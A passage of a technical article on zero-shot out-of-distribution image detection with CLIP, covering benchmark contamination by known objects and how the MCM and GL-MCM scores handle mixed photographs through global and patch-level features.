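A score of 37.62% means that a is at most 0.3762 / 0.595, or 63%, which it would reach only if the detector accepted no photograph without an ID object. The detector therefore rejects at least 37% of the Places photographs in which a person can find an ID object. The score barely constrains b, which could be anywhere from 0 to 93%.

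Could the sample of 400 be misleading? For a share p found in n random images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.595 and n = 373, the smallest number left after removing unclear cases, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 54.5% to 64.5%, so even its lower end is far above 37.62%. For the iNaturalist plants, the true share is probably between 1% and 5%, so contamination can shift the reported FPR95 by only a few points. The formula accounts only for random sampling error, not for disagreements about what counts as an ID object, such as whether to count a distant pole.

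AUROC has the same flaw. Suppose a perfect any-ID detector scores Places photographs with an ID object just like ImageNet photographs. An ImageNet photograph then beats one of these half of the time and beats an uncontaminated photograph every time, so AUROC is

0.595 × 50% + 0.405 × 100% ≈ 70%.

GL-MCM's figure is about 20 points higher. That requires ImageNet photographs to score higher than contaminated Places photographs in at least 84% of pairs. The ID objects in Places may be smaller or less central than those in ImageNet. A detector may also respond to differences between the two collections that are unrelated to the classes. A user who follows the dominant-object rule may want the detector to reject a street with a small car, but not a hayfield when "hay" is on the list. The 59.5% includes both kinds of photograph, so it can't give the right score for that user either.

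### Scores before and after cleaning

Removing the contaminated photographs changes the results a great deal. *In or Out?* tested a Vision Transformer with two detectors on the original samples of 400 and again on the images left after cleaning. One detector used the probability of the top answer, and the other used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's feature vector lies from the average vector of the nearest class, adjusted for how widely the training vectors spread in each direction.

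On Places, the false positive rate fell by 19.6 points for the top probability and by 26.3 points for Mahalanobis distance. On Species, it fell by 25.6 and 33.2 points. Mahalanobis distance, the better detector, improved more on both datasets, so contamination had obscured part of its advantage. For one strong detector on Species, more than 85% of the supposed false positives contained an ID object.

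Rozumnyi and colleagues tested a newer and stronger classifier, EVA-02, on the full versions of the same collections. They tried 21 detectors on each one and reported the lowest FPR95. The table sets their results beside the contamination found in the samples of 400:

| OOD collection | Share with an ID object (*In or Out?*) | Lowest FPR95 with EVA-02 (Rozumnyi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% |
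| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% |
| COOD | 38.2% | 13.8% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% |
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% |

The two cleanest collections have the lowest rates, but the order of the others is irregular because the collections also differ in how much their unknown objects resemble known ones. The 2,715 photographs left after cleaning all eleven samples allow a more direct comparison. The lowest FPR95 on these photographs was 12.2%, while the full collections average about 20% when each is weighted by roughly its share of the cleaned photographs. The comparison is approximate because the best detector varied between collections.

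Choosing the method with the lowest FPR95 is risky when the OOD collection is contaminated with ID objects. The best-scoring method on Places had an FPR95 of 25.3%, so it must have rejected more than half of the photographs with ID objects. A perfect any-ID detector would have had an FPR95 more than 30 points higher.

A cleaned test set can still be difficult. NINCO, the hand-checked set from *In or Out?*, draws its photographs from 64 unknown classes that Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein chose to be difficult. More than half of the classes come from Species, and others from collections of food, scenes and household objects. The researchers inspected the photographs themselves instead of hiring annotators, looked up doubtful cases, and removed photographs in which the unknown object itself was missing, such as pictures of animal tracks.

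MCM, using the same size of CLIP model as Miyai and colleagues, had an average FPR95 of 79.8% across NINCO's 64 classes, compared with 42.74% across the four standard collections. The best classifier trained on ImageNet reached 27.5% on NINCO. Zero-shot detection therefore looks much weaker here, even though contamination can no longer inflate the error. NINCO tests whether a detector can tell a doughnut from a bagel, which is harder than telling a plant from 1,000 mostly unrelated classes.

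### Newer benchmarks

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the first widely used update, fixed only part of the problem. It set up a shared evaluation with a public leaderboard, and its ImageNet test uses neither SUN nor Places. The test has two "near" collections, SSB-hard and NINCO, and three "far" ones, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. NINCO is clean, and iNaturalist and OpenImage-O are nearly clean, but SSB-hard and Textures are not. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) still uses all five.

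Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet collections into near and far by how badly existing detectors did on them, because similarity between classes was too hard to judge. Under that procedure, a collection can seem difficult because its photographs contain ID objects. Such objects appear in 41.6% of SSB-hard, so even a perfect any-ID detector that scored those photographs like ImageNet's would have an AUROC of only 79%.

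Contamination carries over when researchers combine collections. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) merges SSB-hard and NINCO into one "hard" test, on which MCM had an AUROC of 63.72% and GL-MCM 67.43%. SSB-hard, the contaminated collection, has 49,000 images and NINCO has 5,879, so about 89% of the merged test comes from SSB-hard.

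Noda and colleagues built their own benchmark, ImageNet-X, to address another problem: when ID and OOD photographs come from different collections, a detector can use differences in style to tell them apart. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 500 ID and 500 OOD classes, with 25,000 validation photographs on each side. Closely related classes are on opposite sides, so "dalmatian" is ID and "Great Pyrenees" is OOD. On ImageNet-X, AUROC was 74.32% for MCM and 75.36% for GL-MCM, compared with 90.52% and 92.08% on a test made of iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

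ImageNet-X relies on ImageNet's single label for each photograph, and Noda and colleagues don't describe checking the photographs for other objects. If a third of the photographs show a second ImageNet class, and that class is equally likely to fall on either side of the split, about 17% of the OOD photographs would contain an ID object. The real share could be higher, because related objects often appear together and the split deliberately separates related classes. ImageNet also has pairs of classes that mean the same thing, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer". If a split separates such a pair, the same kind of object counts as both known and unknown.

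The same group built two further benchmarks. ImageNet-FS-X applies the split to variants of ImageNet, including artistic renditions and corrupted images. One variant is ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the validation set. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* finds that about 48% of its photographs have several valid labels. Wilds-FS-X uses pictures from wildlife cameras and satellites, which are closer to real applications. On the satellite images, MCM and GL-MCM both scored about 53% AUROC, barely better than guessing. These benchmarks add realistic changes in image style and location, but they still sort whole photographs by a single label.

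The strictest recent repair is Fi-ImageNet-1k, which consists of the 655 validation photographs that turned out to show none of ImageNet's classes. Two annotators judged each candidate separately, using a description by the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, and examples of classes that the object might be confused with. A photograph counted as OOD only if no object of any ImageNet class was visible anywhere in it and the annotators could name what it did show. When the two disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and they left out the photograph if the three could not agree.

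EVA-02's lowest FPR95 on this set was 65.0%, and the standard CLIP model's was 87.0% with the best of seven detectors that use only the ID names. Sampling error is less than four points either way. These rates are much higher than a user should expect on ordinary unknown images, because human checkers had already accepted every photograph in the set as a member of an ImageNet class. In more than half of the photographs, the object is closely related to that class, such as another breed of dog or a near-identical instrument.

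NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k exclude every photograph with a visible ID object. This makes their OOD labels correct under the any-ID rule, but it also leaves them with no mixed images. The benchmark from *FindMeIfYouCan* evaluates unknown objects one at a time, so it doesn't test decisions about the whole photograph.

The ID images in all the ImageNet tests include mixed images, but these are not labeled as mixed, and FPR95 can hide a complete failure on them. The "stretcher" class, for example, contributes 50 of the 50,000 validation photographs. FPR95 allows a detector to reject 5% of ID images, so a detector could reject all 50 because of the people in them and use only 0.1 percentage points of that allowance. Detecting such a failure requires a test set in which every ID image is mixed, like the two that Miyai and colleagues built from MS-COCO and a similar collection, Pascal-VOC.

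## Why can one vector for the whole image miss a known object?

MCM represents each photograph by a single vector v, called the global feature, so a stretcher and the people around it have to share it. As in CLIP classification, s_k is the cosine similarity between v and the text vector for class k. CLIP has to compute the text vectors only once for each list of names. With K names on the list, the MCM score is the largest softmax value:

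S_MCM(x) = max_k exp(s_k / τ) / [exp(s₁ / τ) + … + exp(s_K / τ)].

Nothing in the formula counts objects. An unknown object can affect the score only by changing v.

### Why MCM uses a temperature of 1

CLIP classification commonly uses τ = 0.01, but Ming and colleagues use τ = 1 for MCM. For classification the choice doesn't affect the answer, because dividing all the similarities by the same number leaves the same class on top. A detector, however, compares the scores of different photographs, and the temperature can reverse their order. The table compares an invented photograph of a cat and a dog with the earlier example of a tree. The ID classes are again "cat", "dog" and "stretcher":

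| Photograph | Similarities to the three names | Score at τ = 0.01 | Score at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat and a dog | 0.26, 0.26, 0.16 | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| A tree | 0.19, 0.18, 0.17 | 66.5% | 33.7% |

At τ = 0.01 the tree scores higher than the cat and dog, although it matches every name less well than they match their own. The cat and dog are equally visible, so they split the softmax probability and neither can get more than half. At τ = 1 the cat and dog correctly score higher, but the two scores are very close.

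With a long list of names and τ = 1, a second known object barely lowers the score. Suppose one of 60 names has a similarity of 0.26 and the rest have 0.18. The score is 1.803%, and raising a second name's similarity to 0.26 lowers it only to 1.800%. At τ = 0.01, the same change would lower the score from 98% to about 50%.

Ming and colleagues had a different reason for choosing τ = 1. They observed that an OOD image has nearly the same similarity to every class name, whereas an ID image's best similarity is further above its average. The best similarity alone is a poor score, because its values for ID and OOD images overlap. Softmax at a moderate temperature brings the other similarities into the comparison. CLIP's similarities to class names mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3, where the exponential function is almost a straight line, so at τ = 1 the score is approximately

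S_MCM ≈ (1/K) × [1 + (s_max − s̄) / τ],

where s_max is the best similarity and s̄ is the average. MCM therefore ranks photographs by how far their best match exceeds their average match. Raising τ further shrinks all the differences in proportion, which fits Ming and colleagues' finding that τ = 10 works about as well as τ = 1. At τ = 0.01, by contrast, the score depends mostly on the gap between the best match and its closest rivals.

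They also prove a condition under which softmax can't increase the false positive rate. Let γ₀ be the threshold for the best similarity without softmax, γ the threshold for the MCM score, and s₂ the second-highest similarity of an OOD image. Let δ be an upper limit on how far s₂ exceeds the average of all the similarities except the highest. Softmax does at least as well as the raw similarity if τ is greater than

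T = γ(K − 1)(γ₀ + δ − s₂) / (Kγ − 1).

For a test with 100 ImageNet classes, Ming and colleagues estimated γ₀ = 0.26, δ = 0.03, s₂ = 0.23 and γ = 0.011. These values give T ≈ 0.65, so τ = 1 satisfies the condition. But the denominator of T is only 0.1, so T is very sensitive to rounding in γ. If γ were 0.0106, which also rounds to 0.011, T would be about 1.05 and the proof would no longer cover τ = 1.

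The experiments are better evidence that softmax helps. In the same test, with iNaturalist plants as OOD images, softmax at τ = 1 lowered FPR95 by 22.6 percentage points compared with the raw similarity. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average FPR95 fell from 69.08% to 42.74%. The benefit disappears on some easy tasks. For a list of pet breeds, FPR95 was 0.14% with the raw similarity and 1.70% with MCM.

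Miyai and colleagues tested both temperatures with GL-MCM, which adds a score for image regions. On Pascal-VOC, FPR95 was 43.92% at τ = 0.01 and 31.12% at τ = 1. Each ID image in that test shows objects of only one ID class, so a split between known classes can't explain the difference, which fits Ming and colleagues' argument better.

### How little room the score has

With 60 class names, a photograph that matches all of them equally well scores 1/60, or about 0.0167. In one analysis of their MS-COCO images, which have 60 ID classes, Miyai and colleagues accepted photographs with an MCM score of at least 0.0178. They chose this threshold for the analysis, not for a deployed system, but it shows the scale. At τ = 1, a photograph passes if

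s_max − ln{[exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₆₀)] / 60} ≥ ln(60 × 0.0178) ≈ 0.066.

The term after the minus sign is the log-mean-exponential of the similarities, which is never below their average and almost equals it when the values are this close together. The best class's cosine similarity therefore has to be only about 0.066 above the average. Even a best similarity of 0.30 with all the others at 0.10, near the two ends of CLIP's usual range, would give a score of only 0.0203.

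Because the scores fall in a narrow range, a drop of a few hundredths in the similarity to "dog" can turn an accepted photograph into a rejected one. A second object in the picture can easily cause such a drop. The narrow range is not a fault in itself, since a threshold uses only the order of the scores.

### How CLIP combines patches into one vector

CLIP's image encoder divides a photograph into a grid and computes a vector xᵢ for each patch. In the versions of CLIP built on a ResNet, a final layer combines these vectors by attention pooling:

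v = P(Σᵢ aᵢ V xᵢ), where aᵢ = softmaxᵢ(q(x̄) · k(xᵢ) / D).

Here x̄ is the average of the patch vectors, D is a constant, and q, k and V are linear maps that CLIP learned in training. Another linear map, P, projects the result into the space of the text vectors. The weights aᵢ are positive and add up to 1. A patch gets a large weight if k(xᵢ) matches q(x̄), which depends on the image as a whole.

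Because P is linear, projecting each patch first and combining the patches afterwards gives the same result. With zᵢ = P(V xᵢ), the global feature is simply a weighted sum over patches:

v = Σᵢ aᵢ zᵢ.

CLIP computes v before comparing it with any text, so the weights are the same whether the user is looking for stretchers or for people. Miyai and colleagues regard this as MCM's main problem, because the pooling can't favour ID objects without information about which objects are ID.

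Most tests of MCM instead use a version of CLIP built on a Vision Transformer. This version has an extra vector, the class token, which gathers information from the patches through attention in each layer. Its final value also doesn't depend on the user's list, though it isn't a simple weighted sum of the patches.

To see what pooling can do to the stretcher photograph, suppose that it consists of two regions, a stretcher with vector z_S and a person with vector z_P. Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.5. The list has 60 names, including "stretcher" but not "person". The stretcher region has a similarity of 0.30 to "stretcher" and 0.18 to every other name, and the person region has 0.18 to all 60. If the person takes 80% of the weight, then

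v = 0.2 z_S + 0.8 z_P.

The dot product of v with the text vector for "stretcher" (also of length 1) is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.204, and with every other name it is 0.18. The length of v is √0.84 ≈ 0.917, so the cosine similarities are 0.223 and 0.196. The lead of "stretcher" over the other names has shrunk from 0.12 to about 0.026. The same calculation with other weights gives these scores:

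| Weight of the stretcher | Similarity to "stretcher" | Similarity to the other names | MCM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.300 | 0.180 | 0.0188 |
| 50% | 0.277 | 0.208 | 0.0178 |
| 20% | 0.223 | 0.196 | 0.0171 |
| 0% | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.0167 |

With a threshold of 0.0178, the stretcher needs about 48% of the weight for the photograph to pass. In this example, MCM behaves much like the dominant-object rule, although nobody chose that rule. This may suit a user who wants the rule, but a user who wants every photograph containing a stretcher will lose some. The example also assumes that the person is equally similar to every class name. If the person's clothing resembled another class on the list, MCM might accept the photograph for the wrong reason.

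Miyai and colleagues' analysis suggests that such losses are common. At the threshold of 0.0178, MCM accepted 3,247 of their 5,000 mixed photographs. GL-MCM accepted 3,817 at a threshold that let through about as many OOD images. The largest gain was for traffic lights, from 279 photographs to 412, followed by cats, from 279 to 347. Miyai and colleagues attribute these gains to these objects often appearing with others. Some of the 1,753 photographs that MCM rejected may have failed for other reasons, such as blur or an unusual view, but scoring regions would be less likely to recover those.

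### Large, prominent and central objects

Several studies have tested which objects dominate CLIP's image vector. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) used 3D software to render scenes with one large object and three small ones. They compared each scene's vector with the vectors of single-object images and recorded which of the scene's four objects was closest. For OpenAI's CLIP, the large object was closest in 65.22% of cases, and the small ones in 17.39%, 8.70% and 8.70%. If size had no effect, each object would have been closest in about 25% of cases.

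Abbasi and colleagues also tested real MS-COCO photographs, this time comparing the image vector with the names of the objects, as MCM does. The largest object's name ranked first in 51.49% of cases, and those of the three smaller objects in 24.87%, 13.68% and 9.97%. To explain the preference, they measured how the class token attended to objects in 8,000 rendered scenes and found that larger objects received more attention. Pooling would favor larger objects even if it treated all patches alike, because they cover more patches.

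*Zero-Shot Visual Classification with Guided Cropping* (2023) provides further evidence about the effect of object size. It compared ordinary CLIP with a version that first cropped the photograph around the object. When the test included objects of all sizes, cropping made little difference to accuracy, but it helped more as the test was restricted to smaller and smaller objects.

*Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well CLIP finds all the objects in MS-COCO photographs. CLIP's predictions covered about one object per photograph, while the annotations list 2.9 on average. The paper also reports mean average precision, which measures how highly the photographs containing a class rank when all photographs are sorted by their score for that class, averaged over the 80 classes. CLIP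 reached 36.9%. Chen and colleagues would have expected 65.8% from its accuracy at naming a single object, and a ResNet-101 trained on the task reached 78.5%.

The easiest classes for CLIP included "person", "airplane" and "bus", and the hardest included "mouse", "spoon" and "toothbrush". But "refrigerator" was also among the hardest, and "baseball bat" was the fourth easiest despite being thin. CLIP may recognise the bat from the baseball game around it, and may struggle with the refrigerator because a kitchen scene fits many other objects too. In Miyai and colleagues' MS-COCO test, "toothbrush" is an ID class and "person" is the OOD class that CLIP finds easiest, so a photograph of someone brushing their teeth contains a known object that is hard for CLIP to recognise alongside an unknown one that is easy.

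The scoring method partly explains the low result. Chen and colleagues computed their scores with a softmax over all 80 names, so a prominent object lowers the scores of the others even if the image vector represents them all. The result also depends on the set-up. Elsewhere they report 64.9% for CLIP's initial labels on MS-COCO. Combining these labels with predictions from random crops raised the figure to 70.6%, which suggests that CLIP misses some objects when given only the full image.

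An object's position in the image also affects whether CLIP recognises it. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP on 418 photographs of an object on, under or beside a table, chair or armchair. The object is usually near the centre of the picture in the 105 photographs where it is on the furniture, and usually further out in the other 313. CLIP had to choose between four descriptions: the object, the furniture, both (always the correct answer), or a wrong answer of similar length. A small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) was right for 62.9% of the first group and 31.9% of the second, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A larger one (ViT-L/14) scored 94.2% and 76.7%. All 17 models in the study did worse when the object was off-centre.

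These photographs differ in more than position, since an object under a chair may also look smaller or be partly hidden. To isolate position, Chew and colleagues pasted single objects of a fixed size onto textured backgrounds. For the smallest objects, the small model's accuracy fell from 19.1% in the centre to 15.7% at the edge, and the larger model's fell from 30.5% to 26.0%. Position alone has a modest effect. The gap in the photographs is much larger, probably because the object is at the edge while a piece of furniture is in the middle, which is also the typical problem in a mixed image.

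Chew and colleagues trace the loss to the class token. In one photograph, its attention in the last layer concentrated on a table, while other patches still attended to a bottle and a socket. As a partial remedy, they stopped the class token from attending to itself in the last layer and scaled up its attention to the patches to compensate. The small model's accuracy on off-centre photographs rose from 31.9% to 49.2%, but the larger model's only from 76.7% to 77.3%. The change keeps the patches' relative weights the same, so a central patch has the same advantage over one at the edge as before. The gain must therefore come from reducing the influence of what the class token had already gathered in earlier layers, and rebalancing the last layer's patch weights may not be enough to correct the bias.

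None of these studies reproduces MCM's task exactly. In the studies, the names or pictures of all the objects compete, so a toothbrush can lose to a bus simply because the bus is a better match. MCM's softmax contains only the ID names, so an unknown bus can't compete by name. MCM's result depends on whether "toothbrush" still stands out from the other known names, which it may do even if the bus is a better match. The studies therefore support the pooling explanation, but their error rates don't predict how many mixed images MCM will reject.

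### Information that is in the vector but does not match the text

The vector v may still contain information about the stretcher even if its similarity to "stretcher" is low. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) looked for information in CLIP's image vectors without comparing them with text. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a fixed vector as input. Each probe had to identify the colour of one kind of object in computer-generated scenes, for example whether the cube was red or blue.

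The accuracy of the probes on image vectors fell from about 0.9 in scenes with two objects to about 0.6 in scenes with many. Guessing among the eight colours would give 0.12. Probes on the text vectors of matching descriptions stayed above 0.8. The vector of a crowded image therefore loses some detail but keeps a good deal. The test concerns the colour of an object already known to be in the scene, so it doesn't measure how often CLIP loses an object altogether.

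In another experiment, Koishigarina and colleagues used scenes with many green spheres and red cubes, and half of the scenes also contained one red sphere. A linear classifier on the image vectors detected the red sphere with an accuracy above 0.80 in scenes with up to 35 objects. Comparing the same vectors with captions did no better than guessing. The vectors therefore contained evidence of the red sphere that the comparison with text didn't reveal.

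They found the same discrepancy when CLIP had to choose between a correct caption, such as "red cube and blue sphere", and one with the colours swapped. CLIP chose correctly in 58% of new scenes, where guessing would give 50%. After they trained a single matrix to transform the text vectors, leaving the image vectors unchanged, it chose correctly in 95%. The image vectors must therefore have already contained most of the information about which colour belonged to which object.

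It is unclear whether this applies to a stretcher among people. Swapped colours are difficult because both captions contain the same words, whereas MCM only needs to detect whether a stretcher is present. The matrix that helped with colours also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying single objects, so it may not help MCM.

The result complicates one of Chew and colleagues' arguments. They broke image vectors down into weighted sums of text vectors and found that "dog" was no longer among the main concepts when a dog moved from the centre of the photograph to the edge. They concluded that pooling had lost the information about the dog. But this method can find only information that lines up with text, so it can't show whether the image vector lacks information about the dog or contains information that the word "dog" no longer matches.

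A more direct test would be to train a probe on the global feature to find known objects in the mixed photographs that MCM rejects. If the probe succeeded, better text vectors might be enough to recover those objects. If it failed even with plenty of training examples, a detector would probably have to use the patches.

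## How does matching image regions to class names work?

GL-MCM compares the class names with each patch of the photograph as well as with the whole. The patches that show a stretcher in one corner therefore have their own vectors, separate from those of the people who fill the rest of the picture. The method needs no extra training because CLIP already computes a vector for every patch before combining them.

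### One vector for each patch

In the ResNet versions of CLIP, projection and pooling can swap places, which gives v = Σᵢ aᵢ zᵢ. The swap works even if the projection adds a constant vector b, as linear layers in neural networks usually do. Let uᵢ = V xᵢ, which researchers call the value vector of patch i, and let P(u) = Wu + b. Because the weights aᵢ add up to 1,

P(Σᵢ aᵢ uᵢ) = W(Σᵢ aᵢ uᵢ) + b = Σᵢ aᵢ (W uᵢ + b) = Σᵢ aᵢ P(uᵢ).

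With weights that added up to anything else, the two sides would contain different multiples of b.

Miyai and colleagues then drop the pooling and keep

zᵢ = P(V xᵢ),

the local feature of patch i. It lies in the same space as the text vectors, so a program can compare it with any class name. CLIP's ResNet-50 produces a grid of 7 × 7 patches, or 49 local features. ViT-B/16, a Vision Transformer that cuts the image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, produces 14 × 14, or 196. One patch therefore covers about 2% of the picture in the first model and 0.5% in the second.

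This step comes from research on segmentation, the task of labeling every pixel. Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021) introduced it as MaskCLIP in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*. They expected it to work because captions often mention several things. To match a photograph to a sentence about a batter and an umpire, CLIP has to connect parts of the picture with individual words, even though its training scores only whole images.

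Their results partly support this. They measured mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class by their combined area and averages over the classes. With ViT-B/16, MaskCLIP reached 21.7% on the 59 classes of PASCAL Context, compared with 9.0% for CLIP's unmodified patch outputs. With ResNet-50, the figures were 18.5% and 8.3%. A segmentation model they trained on labelled pixels reached 54.5%, so the local features are far from precise. L-MCM requires less precision because it needs only one well-matched patch on a known object, not an outline.

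The equations above don't show that CLIP splits each vector into several parts, called heads, and pools each part with its own set of weights. Zhou and colleagues note that their own version also leaves this out. The global feature is still a sum of contributions from the patches, but a patch may contribute a lot through one head and almost nothing through another.

### The same step in a Vision Transformer

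A Vision Transformer has no separate pooling layer. In its last attention layer, the class token and every patch each receive a weighted average of all the value vectors. *Brain Mapping with Dense Features* (2024) describes MaskCLIP as removing this averaging, so that each patch outputs its own value vector, which the remaining projections then map into the text space. Zhou and colleagues also add the layer's input back to its output (a residual connection), because transformers normally do this.

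For this kind of model, the swap is only an analogy and no longer exact. After the last attention layer, the class token passes through a residual connection and further non-linear steps, so the local features need not add up to the global one. The evidence that they match text is experimental. This finding has held up well enough that researchers still widely use the value-only set-up as a reference, according to *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026). But *CLIP-DINOiser* (2023) points out that the resulting maps are noisy.

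GL-MCM also depends on CLIP's local features. Miyai and colleagues list this as a limitation because the method would not work with a model that aligns only whole images with text.

### From class names to a decision

Let s_ik be the cosine similarity between local feature zᵢ and the text vector for class k. Local MCM (L-MCM) applies the MCM formula to each patch and keeps the largest value over all patches and names:

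S_L-MCM(x) = max over i and k of exp(s_ik / τ) / [exp(s_i1 / τ) + … + exp(s_iK / τ)].

Global-Local MCM (GL-MCM) multiplies this by the weight λ and adds it to the score of the whole image:

S_GL-MCM(x) = S_MCM(x) + λ S_L-MCM(x).

Miyai and colleagues first published the method as a plain sum, which is the case λ = 1. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Put each of the K class names into a prompt such as "a photo of a stretcher" and compute its text vector.
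2. Run the photograph through CLIP's image encoder and keep both the global feature v and the local features zᵢ.
3. Compute the MCM score from v, with τ = 1.
4. For each patch, compute the K cosine similarities between zᵢ and the text vectors and apply softmax to them.
5. Keep the single largest value from step 4. This is the L-MCM score.
6. Add the MCM score and λ times the L-MCM score.
7. Accept the photograph if the sum is at least the threshold γ.

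The softmax in step 4 runs over the class names separately for each patch. Because patches do not share a total probability, an unknown object elsewhere in the picture cannot take probability away from the patch that shows the stretcher.

With 1,000 names and 196 patches, steps 4 and 5 involve 196,000 similarities, but the image still goes through the encoder only once. Miyai and colleagues measured 31.5 milliseconds per image for GL-MCM and 19.4 for MCM on an A100 graphics processor. GL-MCM used only slightly more memory, 2.14 gigabytes compared with 2.10 for MCM.

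### A worked example

Suppose the list is "stretcher", "dog", "orange" and "cat", with τ = 1 and λ = 1. One photograph shows a stretcher among several people, and the other shows only people. The table gives invented similarities for each whole image and for its best patch:

| | Stretcher | Dog | Orange | Cat | Largest softmax value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretcher and people, whole image | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.253 |
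| Stretcher and people, best patch | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.273 |
| People only, whole image | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| People only, best patch | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.254 |

The value for the stretcher patch, for example, is

e^0.30 / (e^0.30 + 3e^0.18) = 1.350 / (1.350 + 3.592) = 0.273.

The mixed image scores 0.253 + 0.273 = 0.526, and the image of people scores 0.250 + 0.254 = 0.504. A threshold of 0.515 would accept the mixed image and reject the image of people. MCM alone also ranks them correctly, but with a gap of only 0.003. The local score adds 0.019 to that gap.

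The linear approximation of the MCM score at τ = 1 extends to this sum. Let Δ_G be the amount by which the whole image's best similarity exceeds its average similarity, and let Δ_L be the same quantity for the best patch. Then

S_GL-MCM ≈ (1/K) × (1 + λ + Δ_G + λ Δ_L).

GL-MCM thus accepts a photograph when the weighted sum of the two leads, Δ_G + λΔ_L, reaches a threshold. In the example, the mixed image has Δ_G = 0.0125 and Δ_L = 0.09, so most of its score above the minimum comes from one patch.

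Adding the local score can greatly change the effective rule. In the earlier example with 60 names, MCM accepted the stretcher photograph at a threshold of 0.0178 only if the stretcher had at least about 48% of the pooling weight. The corresponding threshold for GL-MCM in Miyai and colleagues' analysis was 0.0358. If one patch shows the stretcher clearly, with a similarity of 0.30 to its name and 0.18 to the others, L-MCM is 0.0188. The global score then has to reach only 0.0170, which takes about 18% of the weight. When such a patch exists, the detector moves from close to the dominant-object rule towards the any-ID rule.

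### Large objects

When an object fills the picture, there may be no single patch that clearly matches its class name. A patch of an elephant's flank, for example, may show only grey skin, which could belong to several things. Miyai and colleagues describe this as the main weakness of L-MCM, which matches each region separately and so may fail to recognise an object that extends over many regions.

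Averaging helps with such an object because it widens the gap between the matching name and the others. Suppose four patches show a dog's head, back, leg and tail. Each patch vector has length 1, with a similarity of 0.24 to "dog" and 0.18 to every other name, and any two patches have a similarity of 0.5. In L-MCM, "dog" leads by 0.06 whichever patch is used. The average of the four vectors has the same dot products with the text vectors, but its length is only √0.625 ≈ 0.79, because the parts in which the patches differ partly cancel. Dividing by that length gives similarities of 0.304 and 0.228, so the lead grows to 0.076. With 100 such patches, it would be 0.084.

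Pooling therefore gives a higher score to class names that match many patches than to those that match only a few. It hides a small stretcher among people but makes a large dog easier to recognise, which is a good reason to keep the global score and add the local one to it.

However, the "fragment" explanation is incomplete for a Vision Transformer, because each patch exchanges information with the others through attention many times before the last layer. The vector for a piece of flank may therefore contain evidence of the whole elephant. This can help with large objects, but it also causes problems.

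### False matches among many patches

L-MCM takes the largest of many values, which gives an unknown image many chances to produce a high one. Suppose each patch of an OOD image has a 0.1% chance of matching some class name strongly enough to pass. If the patches were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be

1 − 0.999⁴⁹ ≈ 5% with 49 patches, and 1 − 0.999¹⁹⁶ ≈ 18% with 196.

Neighbouring patches usually show similar things, so the real increase is smaller. A longer list of names also adds opportunities for a false match.

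Zhou and colleagues show how such a match can arise. PASCAL Context has no class for bears or teddy bears, and MaskCLIP labelled the pixels of a teddy bear "bedclothes", which they consider the most closely related class available. A wrong label is unavoidable here because segmentation must give every pixel one of the available labels. L-MCM can still reject the image if the match is weak, but its list lacks the correct class name, which could have drawn probability away from "bedclothes".

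L-MCM alone also does poorly on patterns without any object. With ImageNet's classes as ID and ViT-B/16 as the encoder, its FPR95 on Textures was 92.39%, hardly better than the 95% expected from guessing, while MCM's was 57.77%. False matches probably explain part of this, since a stripe or a mesh resembles a fragment of many objects. The threshold also matters. ImageNet contains many large objects, and if their local scores are low, the detector needs a lenient threshold to accept 95% of the ID images.

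Liu and colleagues raise a more general objection to patch scores. Fine detail makes a detector more sensitive to subtle differences, but also to noise in single patches and to information that has spread between them. They regard adding a global score as a compromise, since the sum still contains both kinds of error. Their component-based method averages the patches that belong to one part of an object, such as a basket's handle, before comparing the average with text.

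Zhou and colleagues tried a simpler remedy for segmentation, smoothing predictions across patches. They let patches with similar key vectors (the k(xᵢ) of the pooling formula) share their predictions, and mIoU on PASCAL Context rose from 21.7% to 23.9% with ViT-B/16. However, a few classes came to dominate the predictions, and every pixel in one photograph was labelled "horse". For a detector that looks for a small object in a crowded scene, such smoothing could bring back the problem that the patches were meant to solve.

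Another weakness of GL-MCM is that it adds the best score for the whole image to the best score for the patches without checking whether both come from the same class name. A photograph that contains neither a cat nor a stretcher can therefore score higher because the whole image weakly resembles "cat" and part of it weakly resembles "stretcher". Requiring both scores to use the same name would prevent this, but it would also penalise a photograph of a large cat with a small stretcher, which should be easy to accept under the any-ID rule.

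### Patches that describe other parts of the image

A local feature belongs to one position in the grid, but it may not describe what is visible there. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found examples of this in DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without text. About 2% of its patch vectors were roughly ten times as long as the rest. Most were in uniform background areas, where a patch adds little to what its neighbours already show.

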